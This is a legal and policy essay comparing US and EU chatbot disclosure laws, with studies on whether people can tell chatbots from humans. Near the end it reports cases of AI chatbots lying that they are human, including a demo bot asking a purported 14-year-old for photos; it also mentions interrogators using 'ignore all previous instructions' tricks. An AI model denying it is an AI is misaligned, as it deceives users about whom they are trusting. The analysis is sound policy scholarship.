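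These laws and bills use four different wordings. In Maine the chatbot "may" mislead, in AB 410 a person "could" believe, in SB 243 the person "would" be misled, and in AB 1609 the person "is likely to" be. If one ordinary customer in three would take Anna for a human, Maine's wording seems to cover her, but AB 1609's probably doesn't. Professional readers have not kept these wordings distinct. Skadden's *New California 'Companion Chatbot' Law* (2025), a law firm's summary, and the Future of Privacy Forum replace SB 243's "would" with "could". The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1609* analysis gives the trigger as "would be misled", while the enacted words are "is likely to be misled". Either the differences mean little, or a business that relies on a summary could get its duty wrong.

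Complaints about vagueness have concentrated on which products these laws cover. The Future of Privacy Forum, for example, warns that businesses may remain uncertain whether SB 243 applies to more general conversational technology. The reasonable-person test is arguably vaguer. The statutes don't say how old the reasonable person is, how long they have been chatting, or whether they have used a chatbot before. Whether that person would be misled may also change when a business installs a better model.

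Defenders of the test can reply that courts have long applied reasonable-person standards, above all in negligence cases, and that a fixed list of forbidden features would soon be out of date. A ban on human names and photographs, for example, would not cover a nameless bot with a sense of humour. They can also reply that a business that is unsure can add a one-line disclosure to its chat window. This is good advice, but it means the test does little for careful businesses, which will disclose everywhere, and mainly helps those willing to risk not disclosing. Disclosing everywhere also has a drawback. The European Commission warns of "banner blindness", where people see so many notices that they stop reading them.

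### Obvious to whom

Under Article 50, a provider relying on the obviousness exception must "assess and demonstrate" that it is obvious people are dealing with a machine, according to the Commission guidelines. In Maine, whoever brings the case presumably has to show that a reasonable consumer might be misled. If nobody has good evidence either way about how Anna comes across, the European provider would therefore lose and the Maine shop would win.

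The Commission takes the exception's well-informed, observant and circumspect person from EU consumer law, where this person is known as the average consumer. Under the Commission's approach, the provider first identifies who is likely to use the system, including people it did not intend to attract. Anna's provider may have designed the chatbot for adults buying furniture, but anyone can open a chat window on a public website. The provider then considers how well-informed, observant and circumspect the average member of that audience is, taking into account digital and AI literacy and social, cultural and linguistic factors.

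Children, older people and people with disabilities lower the awareness a provider can expect of the average person, because they are part of the group the provider averages. A specialist audience raises it. The guidelines also rule out the exception altogether where the general public can use the system and includes vulnerable people who are less likely to realise they are dealing with a machine. Suppose that 95 of every 100 visitors would recognise Anna as a machine at once and five, all of them elderly, would not. The average visitor would recognise her, but the five elderly visitors are enough to require a notice for all 100.

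A provider could argue that the Commission's approach goes further than the Act, which describes one reasonably observant person and doesn't mention the least observant. The Commission relies on Recital 132, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, which refers to groups who are vulnerable because of age or disability. The Court of Justice could side with the provider, but a company that relied on this argument would be taking a considerable risk to avoid adding one sentence at the top of a chat.

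The guidelines also limit the exception to cases where there is "almost no doubt left" for the average person about the nature of the interaction. The Commission sets this standard because the exception deprives people of a protection, and because it is becoming harder to know whether one is dealing with a machine. It also says that general awareness of chatbots is not enough, since people who know that chatbots exist may still not recognise one. Providers should weigh factors such as writing style, tone of voice, a profile picture that shows a human, and how far the system can personalise what it says. For a robot, visible mechanical parts count towards obviousness.

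Most of the Commission's examples of obvious machines are for trained or restricted audiences. They include code assistants available only to professional developers, diagnostic systems for trained health professionals, and an internal assistant for staff who know that they are using AI. Two are open to anyone. One is AI built into a home appliance that only helps to run the appliance. The other is a character in a single-player video game, where the game makes it clear that no other person could be taking part and even vulnerable players can see that the character is AI. So the exception can apply to systems open to the general public, but only when the situation rules out a human.

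The Commission lists helpdesk chatbots whose replies people may take for human ones, and realistic avatars in virtual reality, as systems that could mislead people. Anna is a helpdesk chatbot with a woman's photograph. Renaming it SofaBot and replacing the photograph with a drawing of a robot would strengthen its provider's case that people can tell it is a machine, but the provider would still have to show that an elderly customer or a ten-year-old would have almost no doubt.

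The guidelines also impose a duty that depends on the actual customer. A provider must design its system to disclose what it is whenever somebody asks or the exchange suggests that the person is likely to be confused. If a customer tells Anna to go home and get some sleep, Anna should reply that she is an AI system. This duty seems closer to Utah's duty to answer a question than to the average-person test, but it can apply even if the customer doesn't ask.

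### Experiments on whether people can tell

The Commission exempts researchers who build a system solely to study whether people can tell it from a human, presumably because a notice would ruin the experiment. Several such studies are relevant to what a reasonable or average person would notice in a text conversation.

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, first circulated in 2025, the cognitive scientists Jones and Bergen (2026) used the format that the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. An interrogator exchanges messages with a hidden human and a hidden machine at the same time, then decides which is the human. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology students and 158 people from Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research. Each person played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human partner. Games lasted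 up to five minutes, and the analysis covers 1,023 of them.

Some machines received only some background facts and a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others were also told to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table shows how often interrogators picked the machine as the human. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

| Machine | Instructions | Students | Prolific participants | Both groups |
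|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Play the character | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Play the character | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Short instruction only | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | Short instruction only | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA, the 1960s program | Fixed rules | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | Short instruction only | 17% | 25% | 21% |

When GPT-4.5 played a character, interrogators chose it over the real human in 185 of 254 games, significantly more often than chance. Because those games lasted only five minutes, Jones and Bergen ran another 396 15-minute games with 205 people. OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5 by then, so Jones and Bergen used GPT-5 instead. They report that interrogators chose three systems as the human at least 50 per cent of the time when the systems were suitably prompted. GPT-4o and ELIZA fell far short of that, so GPT-5 must be the third.

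Customers are in a worse position than these interrogators, who knew that one partner was a machine, as Jones explains in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, and had a real human on the same screen for comparison. Even a reasonably circumspect customer also has no reason to try the methods that worked best. Interrogators were most accurate when they typed something bizarre or used tricks such as telling the partner to ignore all previous instructions. Small talk came up in 61 per cent of games, but asking about the weather or human experiences was among the least effective approaches.

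In other respects the experiment made machines seem more human than they would on a shop's website. The software waited before sending each message, as a person would, whereas Anna may answer in a second. It also talked like a shy teenager, which few shops want from a sales assistant. And people are more likely to expect a machine in a help window than on a plain messaging screen.

Character instructions create a difficulty under Article 50 because the provider owes the notice, but the shop often writes the instructions. Interrogators took GPT-4.5 for the human about twice as often when it was given a character to play as when it wasn't. A provider may be right that the version it tested is obviously artificial but wrong about the version a shop creates, so it is safer to build in the notice.

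*Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study with similar results but a weaker design. It covered language and vision tasks in 72,191 tests, with 1,916 human judges and 37 AI systems. Judges labelled AI conversations as AI in only 47 per cent of cases. Most judges rated a fixed text and, unlike customers, could not ask questions. In a smaller live test, judges could always tell GPT-3.5-Turbo from a person, but could not reliably do the same with LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct when its safeguards were disabled. Simple software classifiers did better than the human judges, though in most tests the researchers had trained only the classifiers. Such classifiers might help a regulator find undisclosed bots, but their accuracy does not support a provider's claim that customers can tell they are talking to a machine.

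In an earlier online game, Human or Not?, people chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether their partner was a person or a bot. According to Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026), in *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, more than 1.5 million people played in the game's first month. They guessed correctly 68 per cent of the time overall, but only 60 per cent when their partner was a bot. Di Maio and colleagues ran their own experiment, which put people and language models together in rooms of four for three minutes, and some participants mistook models for people. The experiment included 17 humans and 19 models, too few to give a reliable rate for such mistakes.

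Spotting AI in other people's conversations, which is closer to what happens on social media, doesn't seem much easier. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people picked out the human discussion from AI-generated ones 61 per cent of the time. They were close to guessing with 16-post threads, which the study suggests may be because long threads make it harder to stay focused.

The participants most like Anna's customers were those in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams, because they didn't know that one of their two chat partners was a language model. They trusted the model significantly more than the human. Some had brief doubts, usually because the partner seemed to know too much. Once the researchers revealed that one partner was a model, 20 of the 22 participants correctly said which, and the researchers attribute this mostly to hindsight. The sample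 was small, but hindsight is a problem for anyone applying these laws. A judge reading Anna's messages already knows that Anna is software, so the stock apologies and perfect spelling will look like obvious clues.

People also mistake humans for machines. *Are you an AI?* (2026) examined 1,157 crisis counselling conversations in which the client suspected that the counsellor was an AI. Suspicion was associated with slow, repetitive or impersonal replies and with questions that the counsellor had not answered directly. Busy people reply in these ways too, especially when they handle several chats at once or follow a safety script. The counsellor reassured the client in 975 of the conversations and steered back to the client's problem in the other 182, where 95 clients kept pressing, left or became frustrated. If people treat ordinary human failings as signs of a machine, a customer who suspects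 Anna hasn't necessarily recognised her as one, so a shop can't show that the machine was obvious just by producing transcripts full of suspicious customers.

The evidence on age is mixed. Jones and Bergen found that age, knowledge of language models and frequency of chatbot use had no consistent effect on how well people told humans from machines in text conversations. *Human or Machine?* (2026) found that younger people and those with more AI experience were better at detecting synthetic voices. The text experiments tested students and paid online workers, not young children or people in their eighties, so they don't refute the Commission's assumption that these groups need more protection, but they do suggest that younger, more experienced adults need it too.

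### What happens when nobody can tell

A court could compare these error rates with the statutes' wording if it accepted them as evidence of what a reasonable person would do. GPT-4.5 without a character fooled interrogators in 36 per cent of games, which is enough for "may mislead" but probably not for "is likely to be misled". When it played a character, it fooled them in 73 per cent, which meets every American version of the test. The rates are far too high for the obviousness exception, and no language model in the experiment came close to the Commission's standard of "almost no doubt". Even ELIZA passed for human in 23 per cent of games. That figure probably overstates how convincing ELIZA is, because interrogators had to choose between two partners and some errors had nothing to do with the machine, for example when the human partner behaved strangely.

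As chatbots get better at imitating people, reasonable-person tests and Article 50 move towards the same result. A reasonable-person test requires a business to give notice when people would be fooled, so the duty grows as more people are. Article 50 exempts a provider when people would not be fooled, so the exception shrinks. Eventually nearly every conversational chatbot would need a notice under both, except where the speaker could not be human, as with a chatbot built into an oven. The reach of California's bot law doesn't change, because it depends on whether the person using the bot intends to mislead. That law may even matter less, since a shop that once had to invent a life story for Anna can now install a model that people will take for human without the shop lying.

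People judge by what they expect as well as by what they notice in the conversation, and this argument leaves out their expectations. Suppose that software runs 90 per cent of shop chat windows and that customers can't tell it from staff. A sensible customer will assume that she is talking to a machine and will be right nine times out of ten. An American shop could then argue that Anna would not mislead a reasonable person because nobody expects a human any more, and the duty to disclose would shrink even though the imitation had become perfect. The experiments can't test this, because Jones and Bergen's interrogators always knew that exactly one of their two partners was human, whereas a customer has to guess how common bots are.

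The argument wouldn't work in Europe, because the Commission doesn't accept general awareness as recognition and one mistake in ten is too many to count as "almost no doubt". Whether it would work in the United States is an open question, and its strength there will depend on what customers are used to. *Human or Machine?* suggests that growing familiarity with AI may make it harder for machines to pass as human, which would also help a shop.

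Disclosure laws will affect what customers expect. If most chatbots open with a notice, people will start to assume that a chat without one is with a person. A shop could then mislead a reasonable customer just by leaving the notice out.

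## The free speech argument over which bots can be covered

The simplest bot disclosure law would require a notice from every bot, but American legislators have mostly avoided writing one, in large part because of free speech law. The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them, and a law requiring a notice on Anna, the furniture shop's chatbot, makes the shop speak. Whether the state may do that depends partly on whose speech Anna's messages are and partly on what harm the notice prevents. California's legislators argued about both questions in 2018, and again in 2025 when they were considering a very different kind of machine.

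### How the 2018 bill shrank

When Hertzberg introduced SB 1001 in February 2018, it proposed technical changes to the rules on when a retailer may return wine to its seller. CalMatters' legislative tracker shows that the bot provisions replaced that text on 14 March, and four more drafts followed.

| Draft | What counted as a bot | What the ban covered | What platforms had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
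| 14 March | Software that a reasonable person can't tell from a human | Intending to mislead, without a notice, on any subject | With 50 million monthly US visitors: investigate reports within 72 hours, and decide whether to label or remove the bot |
| 26 April | An account that is automated or imitates a person's | Intending to mislead someone about the bot's identity. The law presumed this intent if there was no notice | The same |
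| 25 May | An account that imitates a person's, automated or not | The same, but without the presumption against a bot that gave no notice | The same, for sites of any size |
| 21 June | An automated account that imitates a person's or an organisation's | Misleading someone about identity in order to deceive them about content, to make a sale or influence a vote | Nothing |
| 24 August | An automated account whose activity is all, or substantially all, not the result of a person | The same as in June | Nothing |

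Successive drafts narrowed the bill in some ways and broadened it in others. After opponents complained that the March draft's definition was too broad, Hertzberg accepted amendments, which the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis records. But the April definition covered every automated account, and anyone who ran one without a notice had to prove they did not intend to mislead. The May draft removed that presumption, but it also removed the word "automated", so a parody account would have counted as a bot even if a comedian typed every post. It removed the size threshold too, so a village forum would have had the same 72 hours as Facebook.

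The June draft narrowed the bill from hidden bots in general to fraud committed through hidden bots. According to an Assembly analysis in CalMatters' record, a ban tied to commercial fraud and elections was more likely to survive in court, because fraudulent commercial speech gets less constitutional protection than most speech and the state has a compelling interest in honest elections. The analysis expressed less confidence about the election ban, since political speech gets the strongest protection. The act says that if a court strikes down one part or application of it, the rest stands, so the ban on sales bots could presumably stand without the ban on election bots.

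In Capital Public Radio's *Bot Bill Moves Ahead In California Legislature But Not Without Opposition* (22 June 2018), Hertzberg played down the change, saying that the core of the bill was the same and that Facebook would have to tell people when a computer was talking to them. The 21 June draft, as reproduced on the bill-tracking site LegiScan, places no duties on Facebook.

### The argument step by step

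The best-developed objection came from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, or EFF, a San Francisco non-profit that works on civil liberties online. Its letters to senators in April and May 2018, together with a blog post that May, amount to an argument with five premises:

1. A scripted bot carries its author's words. Somebody wrote the lines, or the program that assembles them, and courts have treated computer code itself as protected expression.
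2. The author has speech rights, which include the right to say nothing and the right to speak anonymously.
3. A compelled label burdens those rights, because it adds a statement the author did not choose and changes how people take the rest.
4. A law that burdens speech needs a sufficient justification. EFF expected courts to apply at least "intermediate scrutiny", under which a rule must serve a significant public interest unrelated to suppressing speech, be narrowly tailored to that interest, and leave speakers ample other ways to get their message across.
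5. Fraud and election manipulation do not justify labelling bots that have nothing to do with either.

So a legislature may cover particular harmful bots but not bots in general. EFF (2018) gave examples of what a general rule would catch, including a Twitter account that posted poetry without identifying itself as a bot, and another that tricked quarrelsome people into arguing with it. A label would spoil the second account's joke. EFF also drew on the legal scholars Madeline Lamo and Ryan Calo, who doubted that an artist whose work depends on the audience not knowing whether a human is behind it could convey the same thing any other way.

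EFF did not oppose every label. In the blog post, it proposed asking why it matters in a given case that the speaker is a bot and not a human. For bots that push a candidate, EFF's answer was that automation lets a few people pass themselves off as a crowd. But EFF denied that mistaking a bot for a human is by itself a harm that can justify a disclosure law.

The main disagreement is whether a bot that says only true things harms people by letting them think it is human. Suppose a chatbot called Anna truthfully tells a customer that an armchair is beech and costs $400, and the customer leaves thinking a pleasant woman helped her. In EFF's view, the customer has lost nothing the law should protect. Article 50 of the AI Act is based on the opposite view, that people need to know what they are talking to in order to decide how far to trust it.

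### Proving that you are human

EFF's other worry was that the 72-hour rule could harm people wrongly accused of being bots, though it accepted that a label does not reveal anyone's name. If a dissident posts under a pseudonym and her opponents report her account as a bot, the platform has three days to decide whether it is one. It can check her internet address, mouse movements and keystroke timing, but these are poor evidence, because people who use privacy tools such as Tor and disabled people who dictate their posts also look suspicious. Conversational tests fail when a human and a program run the account together, which EFF called a "centaur". The platform can avoid trouble by labelling or removing the account, so it has little reason to investigate further. If the dissident appeals, the platform's obvious next step is to ask for her identity documents, which would force her to choose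 between her anonymity and her audience.

The March draft defined a bot as something that a reasonable person could not recognise. In its April letter, EFF (2018) asked how a platform was supposed to recognise one in under 72 hours. EFF also compared the scheme with the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the federal law under which platforms take down material that somebody says infringes copyright. It wrote that platforms comply even with absurd requests under that law because complying is safer than checking. Labelling an account instead of removing it could still do damage, since the label was meant to make readers discount what the account said.

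This is a strong argument against making platforms police bots, but a much weaker one against making a bot's owner give notice. The furniture shop already knows that Anna is software and doesn't have to check anyone's identity to find out. Most of the worry therefore went away when the June draft dropped the platform duties, though anyone who wants to enforce the law against an anonymous account still has to find out who runs it. If a legislature revived the platform duties today, the risk of false accusations would probably be greater than in 2018, because chatbots are now much harder to tell from people.

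After the governor signed the bill, EFF called the changes a crucial victory. It liked that the final definition of a bot left out holiday auto-replies and scheduled tweets. It also praised the act for applying only to platforms with 10 million or more monthly US visitors. This repeats Schwartz's misreading, because the ban itself has no such threshold.

Consumers Union (2018), the advocacy arm of Consumer Reports, thought the same definition ruined the bill. In a letter dated 30 August, the day the Assembly passed the bill, the group argued that most fraudulent accounts are "automation-aided" but largely run by humans, such as one person operating 100 accounts as a full-time job. It wanted the bill to target artificial amplification instead of automation. This objection conflicts with the free speech objection, because the claim to free speech is stronger the more a human writes, and according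 to Consumers Union the worst operators write a great deal.

### The replies

Defenders of disclosure laws can accept that the furniture shop has speech rights and still argue that a label does those rights little harm. A 2025 California legislative committee analysis of AB 410 makes this argument. It quotes *Citizens United v. Schneiderman* (2018), in which a federal appeals court said that courts review disclosure requirements less strictly than other speech rules and routinely uphold them.

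The precedent isn't a close fit because it concerned charities that had to tell New York State who their donors were, and in 2021 the Supreme Court struck down a similar rule in California. The analysis also cites *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), in which the federal appeals court that covers California sided with the social network X against a state law requiring reports on how platforms moderate content. So a law can still fail in court even if it is called a disclosure rule. States have had more room to regulate advertising since *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court case about a lawyer's advertisements, which lets them require businesses to include purely factual, uncontroversial information. "This is a chatbot" is plainly factual. Maine's and Utah's laws deal with trade and consumer transactions, so they mostly fall under this more lenient standard.

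Another reply is that a label doesn't change the content. According to the committee's analysis, AB 410 would let a bot chat about sex, drugs and rock 'n' roll provided it told people that it was a bot. This seems right in Anna's case, since the armchair is still beech and still costs $400. It doesn't work for the bot that picks arguments, because its content depends on people not knowing that it is a bot. EFF also argues that readers discount labelled speech, but supporters of labels can agree with that. They want people to adjust their trust, and they see this as a benefit to the listener, while EFF describes it as a burden on the speaker.

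The reply that has gained most since 2018 is that a bot's words are not necessarily its author's. In 2018 the Assembly's privacy committee headed part of its analysis "Bots (essentially) have speech rights, too", reasoning that a person or company always speaks through a bot. In 2025 the same committee distinguished programs that follow hand-written rules from machine learning. A program that follows hand-written rules cannot depart from its programmer's message. In machine learning, developers supply data and an objective instead of rules, the system works out the relationships itself, and it may produce sentences that no one foresaw or wanted.

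The committee found support for this in Justice Amy Coney Barrett's concurring opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a Supreme Court case about Texas and Florida laws that restricted how social media companies moderate posts. The majority generally affirmed that the First Amendment protects a platform's editorial choices, even when algorithms carry them out. Barrett agreed when an algorithm applies a human's choice, but if a company lets a large language model decide what to remove, she was not sure that "a human being with First Amendment rights made an inherently expressive 'choice'". Her concurrence doesn't bind lower courts, and it concerns removing posts, not writing them.

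The committee quotes several law professors who take a similar view. Lawrence Lessig thinks that at some point along a continuum, a machine's speech can no longer be attributed to its coders. Cass Sunstein compares AI with toasters, which have no First Amendment rights, and suggests that restricting the speech of Frankenstein's monster probably wouldn't violate Dr Frankenstein's rights. But he adds that restrictions on AI speech can still violate the rights of human beings. Eugene Volokh and his co-authors agree that AI programs have no self to express, but they lean towards protecting what the programs produce, partly because readers have a right to receive it.

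Volokh and his co-authors also see a problem with drawing the line by how much a human contributed. Suppose a campaigner for rent control spends a month writing instructions for a chatbot and correcting its answers until it argues exactly as she would. The bot could well count as a conduit for her ideas, even though a model chooses every word. A landlords' group that switches on an off-the-shelf chatbot with one line of instructions has a much weaker claim that the bot is expressing the group's ideas. Most bots fall in between, and the committee quotes the warning that courts would face "highly fact-specific inquiries and murky line-drawing". It compares this with the approach of the US Copyright Office, which denies copyright to purely AI-generated material and otherwise decides case by case whether a human contributed enough to count as an author.

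If the distinction holds, scripted bots have the strongest free speech claim against being labelled, and fluent generative bots have the weakest. That suits legislators, because generative bots are also more likely to fool people.

### How AB 410 changed

The version of AB 410 that reached the committee in 2025 was close to the universal rule that EFF had fought in 2018. It required bots to disclose themselves before any interaction, whatever their purpose. EFF argued in a letter of concern that a rule not limited to malicious or deceptive bots served no significant interest and violated the First Amendment. Oakland Privacy, a campaign group, opposed the bill and defended the 2018 act, which tied disclosure to deception for money or votes. It said that whistleblowers depend on anonymity and might one day use bots, and it mentioned a harmless bot that one of its members had built to tweet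 whenever surveillance technology appeared on a Bay Area council's agenda.

The committee's amendments made three main changes to what the bill covered:

- The duty moved from the bot to the person using it. Oakland Privacy had objected that the original wording seemed to treat generative AI as a kind of person.
- The bill would apply only to bots communicating autonomously. This matched a 2024 California law that requires no disclaimer on AI-generated messages to patients if a licensed health care provider has read them.
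- It would apply only to bots that a reasonable person could take for human, which let out cartoon characters in video games.

The committee did not cite free speech as a reason for any of these changes, but its constitutional defence of the bill depends on the last two. It argued that a generative bot that runs without human oversight and can pass for a person has only a weak connection to anybody's speech. It also saw a strong case that, in virtually any context where people might really be fooled, the state has an important interest in letting them know they are talking to a bot. This directly contradicts EFF's claim that mistaking a bot for a person does not, by itself, cause a harm the law can address.

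The amendments did not limit the bill to any particular purpose, so they answered only part of the objection. EFF's poetry account would still have needed a notice if a language model wrote the verses unsupervised and readers could take them for a human's. The committee conceded that some bots might follow a person's message so closely that the bill would affect that person's rights, but it did not resolve those cases. An operator who personally approved every post on 100 fake accounts could have argued that none of them was communicating autonomously. AB 410 never became law, so no court had to decide whether the amendments had narrowed it enough.

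## What notice must be given, when and by whom

If a bot disclosure law covers Anna, the furniture shop's chatbot, and customers could mistake it for a person, a company must tell them it is a chatbot, in a form they will notice and early enough to matter. The laws differ on which company must give this notice, how often the company must repeat it, and what the chatbot must say if a customer asks whether it is human.

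### The shop or its supplier

California's bot law and Maine's chatbot law make the business that uses the chatbot responsible for giving notice. If the shop buys Anna from a software supplier and the chat window has no notice, the shop is responsible, although it may have a claim against the supplier under their contract.

Paragraph 1 of Article 50 makes the supplier responsible because it is the provider. Often a third company trained the language model on which the supplier built its chatbot. Article 50 does not apply to models as such, so the model's developer has no duty under it to Anna's customers unless it also provides the chatbot. The European Commission merely encourages model developers to build in features that make disclosure easier. A provider that releases a finished chatbot under an open-source licence still has the duty, but releasing only a component, such as a model or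 a software library, does not create it.

Suppose the supplier sells a product called HelpBot, which opens every chat with "You are interacting with an AI system". The shop renames it Anna and adds a photograph of a smiling woman. The shop probably remains a deployer, because renaming a system is not the same as developing one. Under the AI Act, anyone who puts their own name on another company's system becomes its provider only if the system is high-risk, such as software for screening job applicants. If the shop had paid a developer to build Anna and launched it under the shop's own brand, the shop would be the provider.

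The supplier must ensure that everyone who talks to its system is informed that they are talking to a machine, whichever business deploys it, but the new human name and the photograph, which the supplier did not choose, undermine its notice. A cautious supplier would make the notice impossible to switch off, because a system that lets shops switch it off is arguably not designed to inform people at all.

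A shop could still hide the notice, for example by covering it with another element of its web page. The supplier could then argue that the system complied when sold, and the shop could argue that paragraph 1 does not bind deployers. There may be nobody to penalise under paragraph 1 unless hiding the notice counts as modifying the system, which would make the shop a provider. EU consumer law bans misleading statements and omissions about the main characteristics of a product or service, but that rule fits a paid chatbot subscription much better than a sofa shop's help window.

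In the United States the name matters because, under California's bot law, it is evidence that the shop intended to mislead. California's AB 1609 goes further from 1 January 2027 for customer service chatbots at businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The enacted text, which appears in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), an entry on a bill-tracking site, requires notice and separately bans representing that the chatbot is human. Giving notice is no defence to breaking the ban. If a national chain shows the photograph with "AI-generated replies" in small type underneath, a prosecutor could argue that the photograph breaks the ban despite the caption. The chain would answer that nobody can be misled by a picture with that caption. The statute does not mention names or pictures, so either side could be right.

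### Words that count and words that don't

California's bot law requires a disclosure that is "clear, conspicuous, and reasonably designed" to inform people that they are communicating with a bot (Public.law, *Business and Professions Code section 17941*), but it doesn't prescribe wording, type size or position on the screen. Because the standard is "reasonably designed", a court would judge the notice itself, so a shop with a prominent banner is presumably safe even if one customer swears that she never saw it. A grey line at the foot of the page would probably fail, because customers typing at the top of a chat window have no reason to look there.

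AB 1609 also requires the notice to be in the medium in which the chatbot interacts with the customer. A voice bot that answers the chain's phone must therefore identify itself aloud, even if the chain's website has a notice.

The AI Act requires information that is "clear and distinguishable". The European Commission reads "clear" as noticeable, easy to understand and accessible, including to people with disabilities. A notice is distinguishable if people can easily tell it apart from whatever surrounds it. The Commission's guidelines give examples of notices that meet the standard and of notices that do not meet it alone:

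| Notice | Enough alone? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "You are interacting with an AI system", displayed prominently | Yes | It describes the other party plainly |
| "This is an AI-powered assistant", spoken as a call begins | Yes | The caller hears it before anything else |
| A sentence in the terms and conditions | No | Few customers read them |
| An invisible watermark or metadata | No | Customers cannot perceive it |
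| A reference to an "assistant" | No | Human beings are assistants too |
| "Services on this website use AI" | No | It doesn't identify which service |
| "This system uses LLMs" | No | It names a technology without explaining what it means for the customer |
| A distinctive tone on a call | No | Callers may not know what it means |

The word "assistant" appears in both an accepted notice and a rejected one, so the Commission's objection is to leaving out "AI". The Commission accepts a chatbot that begins by mentioning that it is based on AI technology, but rejects a bare statement that a system uses LLMs (large language models), perhaps only because many customers don't know the abbreviation. It also wants the notice to state explicitly that the other party is artificial and not human. "Anna uses AI to answer you faster" would be a poor choice, because an employee called Anna might use AI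 too.

American statutes require slightly different messages. In California, anyone who uses a bot to communicate with people must disclose that it is a bot. In Utah, a customer who asks must be told that she is dealing with generative AI and not a human. New York's law on AI companions, set out in the New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025), requires a statement "that the user is not communicating with a human". A greeting such as "I'm Anna, an AI companion" satisfies the Commission but, on a literal reading, not New York, because the user has to infer that Anna is not human. A company that sells in all of these places could cover the different requirements by writing "Anna is a generative AI system, not a human being".

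A European provider must also consider who will receive the notice. Having children, older people or people with disabilities in the audience makes the obviousness exception harder to claim, and it also affects the notice's wording and format. For children, the Commission expects simple wording in an official language of the country where the provider offers the service. A written banner may not reach a blind customer, so the guidelines recommend combining text, sound and visual cues. They also recommend putting the notice near the box where people type.

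### First contact and reminders

California's bot law doesn't specify when the disclosure must be made. The better reading is that a notice isn't reasonably designed to inform customers if it arrives after they have decided, but a court would have to infer this from the word "inform" and the section's purpose. A shop could argue instead that it is protected if its bot, Anna, discloses that it is a bot in the email confirming the purchase.

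Article 50 requires that each person get the notice no later than their first interaction. If the furniture shop keeps a tablet running Anna in its showroom, the second customer to pick it up must get the notice too. The Commission expects at least one notice at the start of each session.

One prominent notice is usually enough. The Commission considers reminders likely to be necessary in riskier settings, including conversations with vulnerable people, companions to which users may become attached, and exchanges where users may be in distress. It also lists complaints handling and subjects where a misled person could easily come to harm, such as financial, legal and health advice. Anna's conversation about a late sofa is a complaint, so an ordinary help window may need more than its opening banner. On voice calls, the Commission suggests reminders after an interruption or when the system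 changes role, as Anna does in switching from tracing the sofa to selling armchairs. The guidelines set no interval for reminders.

By contrast, the laws on companion chatbots set the timing of notices in hours. The table compares New York, California and Washington, whose rules take effect in 2027. The sources discussed below are Mayer Brown's summary of the Washington law and the text of the California laws.

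| Law | All users | Minors |
|---|---|---|
| New York | At the start, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours | The same |
| California, to the end of 2026 | When a reasonable person would be misled | At least every three hours, with a reminder to take a break, if the operator knows the user is a minor |
| California, from 1 July 2027 | When a reasonable person would be misled | Periodically during long conversations, in language suited to a child |
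| Washington, from 2027 | At the start and at least every three hours | At the start and every hour |

Oregon follows California's approach for adults. Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) describes Oregon's law as requiring notice when a user would believe they are interacting with a natural person.

New York's fixed timetable for reminders makes sense if the aim is to weaken attachment. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, told BTPM's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors* (2025) that people can know a companion is AI and still start to treat it as human. He thinks a reminder interrupts that attachment as it develops. A reasonable-person test doesn't cover such users. The public health researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo dispute the benefit of reminders in *Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky* (2026). They argue that people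 who knowingly seek out a chatbot's company may gain little from being told it isn't human, and that the reminder could deepen the distress of someone who is already isolated. They draw on existing research and did not test New York's rule, which most needs testing on these users.

The three-hour interval also affects fewer conversations than it seems to. Someone who talks to a companion for two hours every evening sees one notice a day. Much depends on what counts as a single conversation, and Mondaq's *California and New York Launch AI Companion Safety Laws* points out that New York's law does not specify when one interaction ends and another begins. Suppose a user sends a message every 40 minutes from 8 a.m. to 8 p.m. If that is one continuing interaction, the operator must give notice at 8 a.m., 11 a.m., 2 p.m., 5 p.m. and 8 p.m. If each message and its reply count as a separate interaction,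 the operator must give only one notice that day.

California is replacing its three-hour reminder rule for minors, described in a California Legislature analysis of SB 243, with Adam's Law, signed in September 2026. According to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), which reproduces the enacted text, children's sessions will by default be limited to one hour at a time and two hours a day, and only a parent can change those limits. A three-hour reminder would never appear under these default limits. Operators will instead have to repeat the notice "periodically during extended interactions", which leaves them to choose the interval.

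*Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) notes that the act takes effect on 1 January 2027 but that most of its new obligations start on 1 July. The section that deletes the old reminder has no delayed start date, but the section that creates the new one does. Taken alone, the act therefore leaves California without any timed reminder for children in the first half of 2027. Another bill amending the same rules, described in GovBuddy's *SB 300* (2026), could change that if it also became law.

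From July, an operator that doesn't determine its users' ages must give all of them, even adults, the protections meant for children, including the periodic notice.

### A label on the screen and an answer in the conversation

A notice at the start of a chat doesn't prevent the machine from later typing something that contradicts it, as two cases WIRED reported in 2024 show.

The first involved Bland AI, whose software makes and answers phone calls for businesses. In *This Viral AI Chatbot Will Lie and Say It's Human*, WIRED described telling the company's public demonstration bot to call as if from a children's dermatology clinic, ask an imaginary 14-year-old patient to upload photos of her upper thigh, and tell her it was human. The bot did so. In later tests, it denied being an AI even without being told to lie. Because a phone call can't display a label, a patient who missed an opening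 announcement, or wasn't given one, could find out that the caller was a bot only by asking.

The second involved Meta's character chatbots, which talk to users as invented personalities and also denied being AI. Meta labels such characters as AI in its apps, which might have satisfied a law that required only a label. But a user who asks has usually seen the label and begun to doubt it, perhaps because she suspects that a person types the replies with AI's help. A false answer then undoes whatever good the label did. However, a rule that applied only to answers would give no notice to users who didn't ask.

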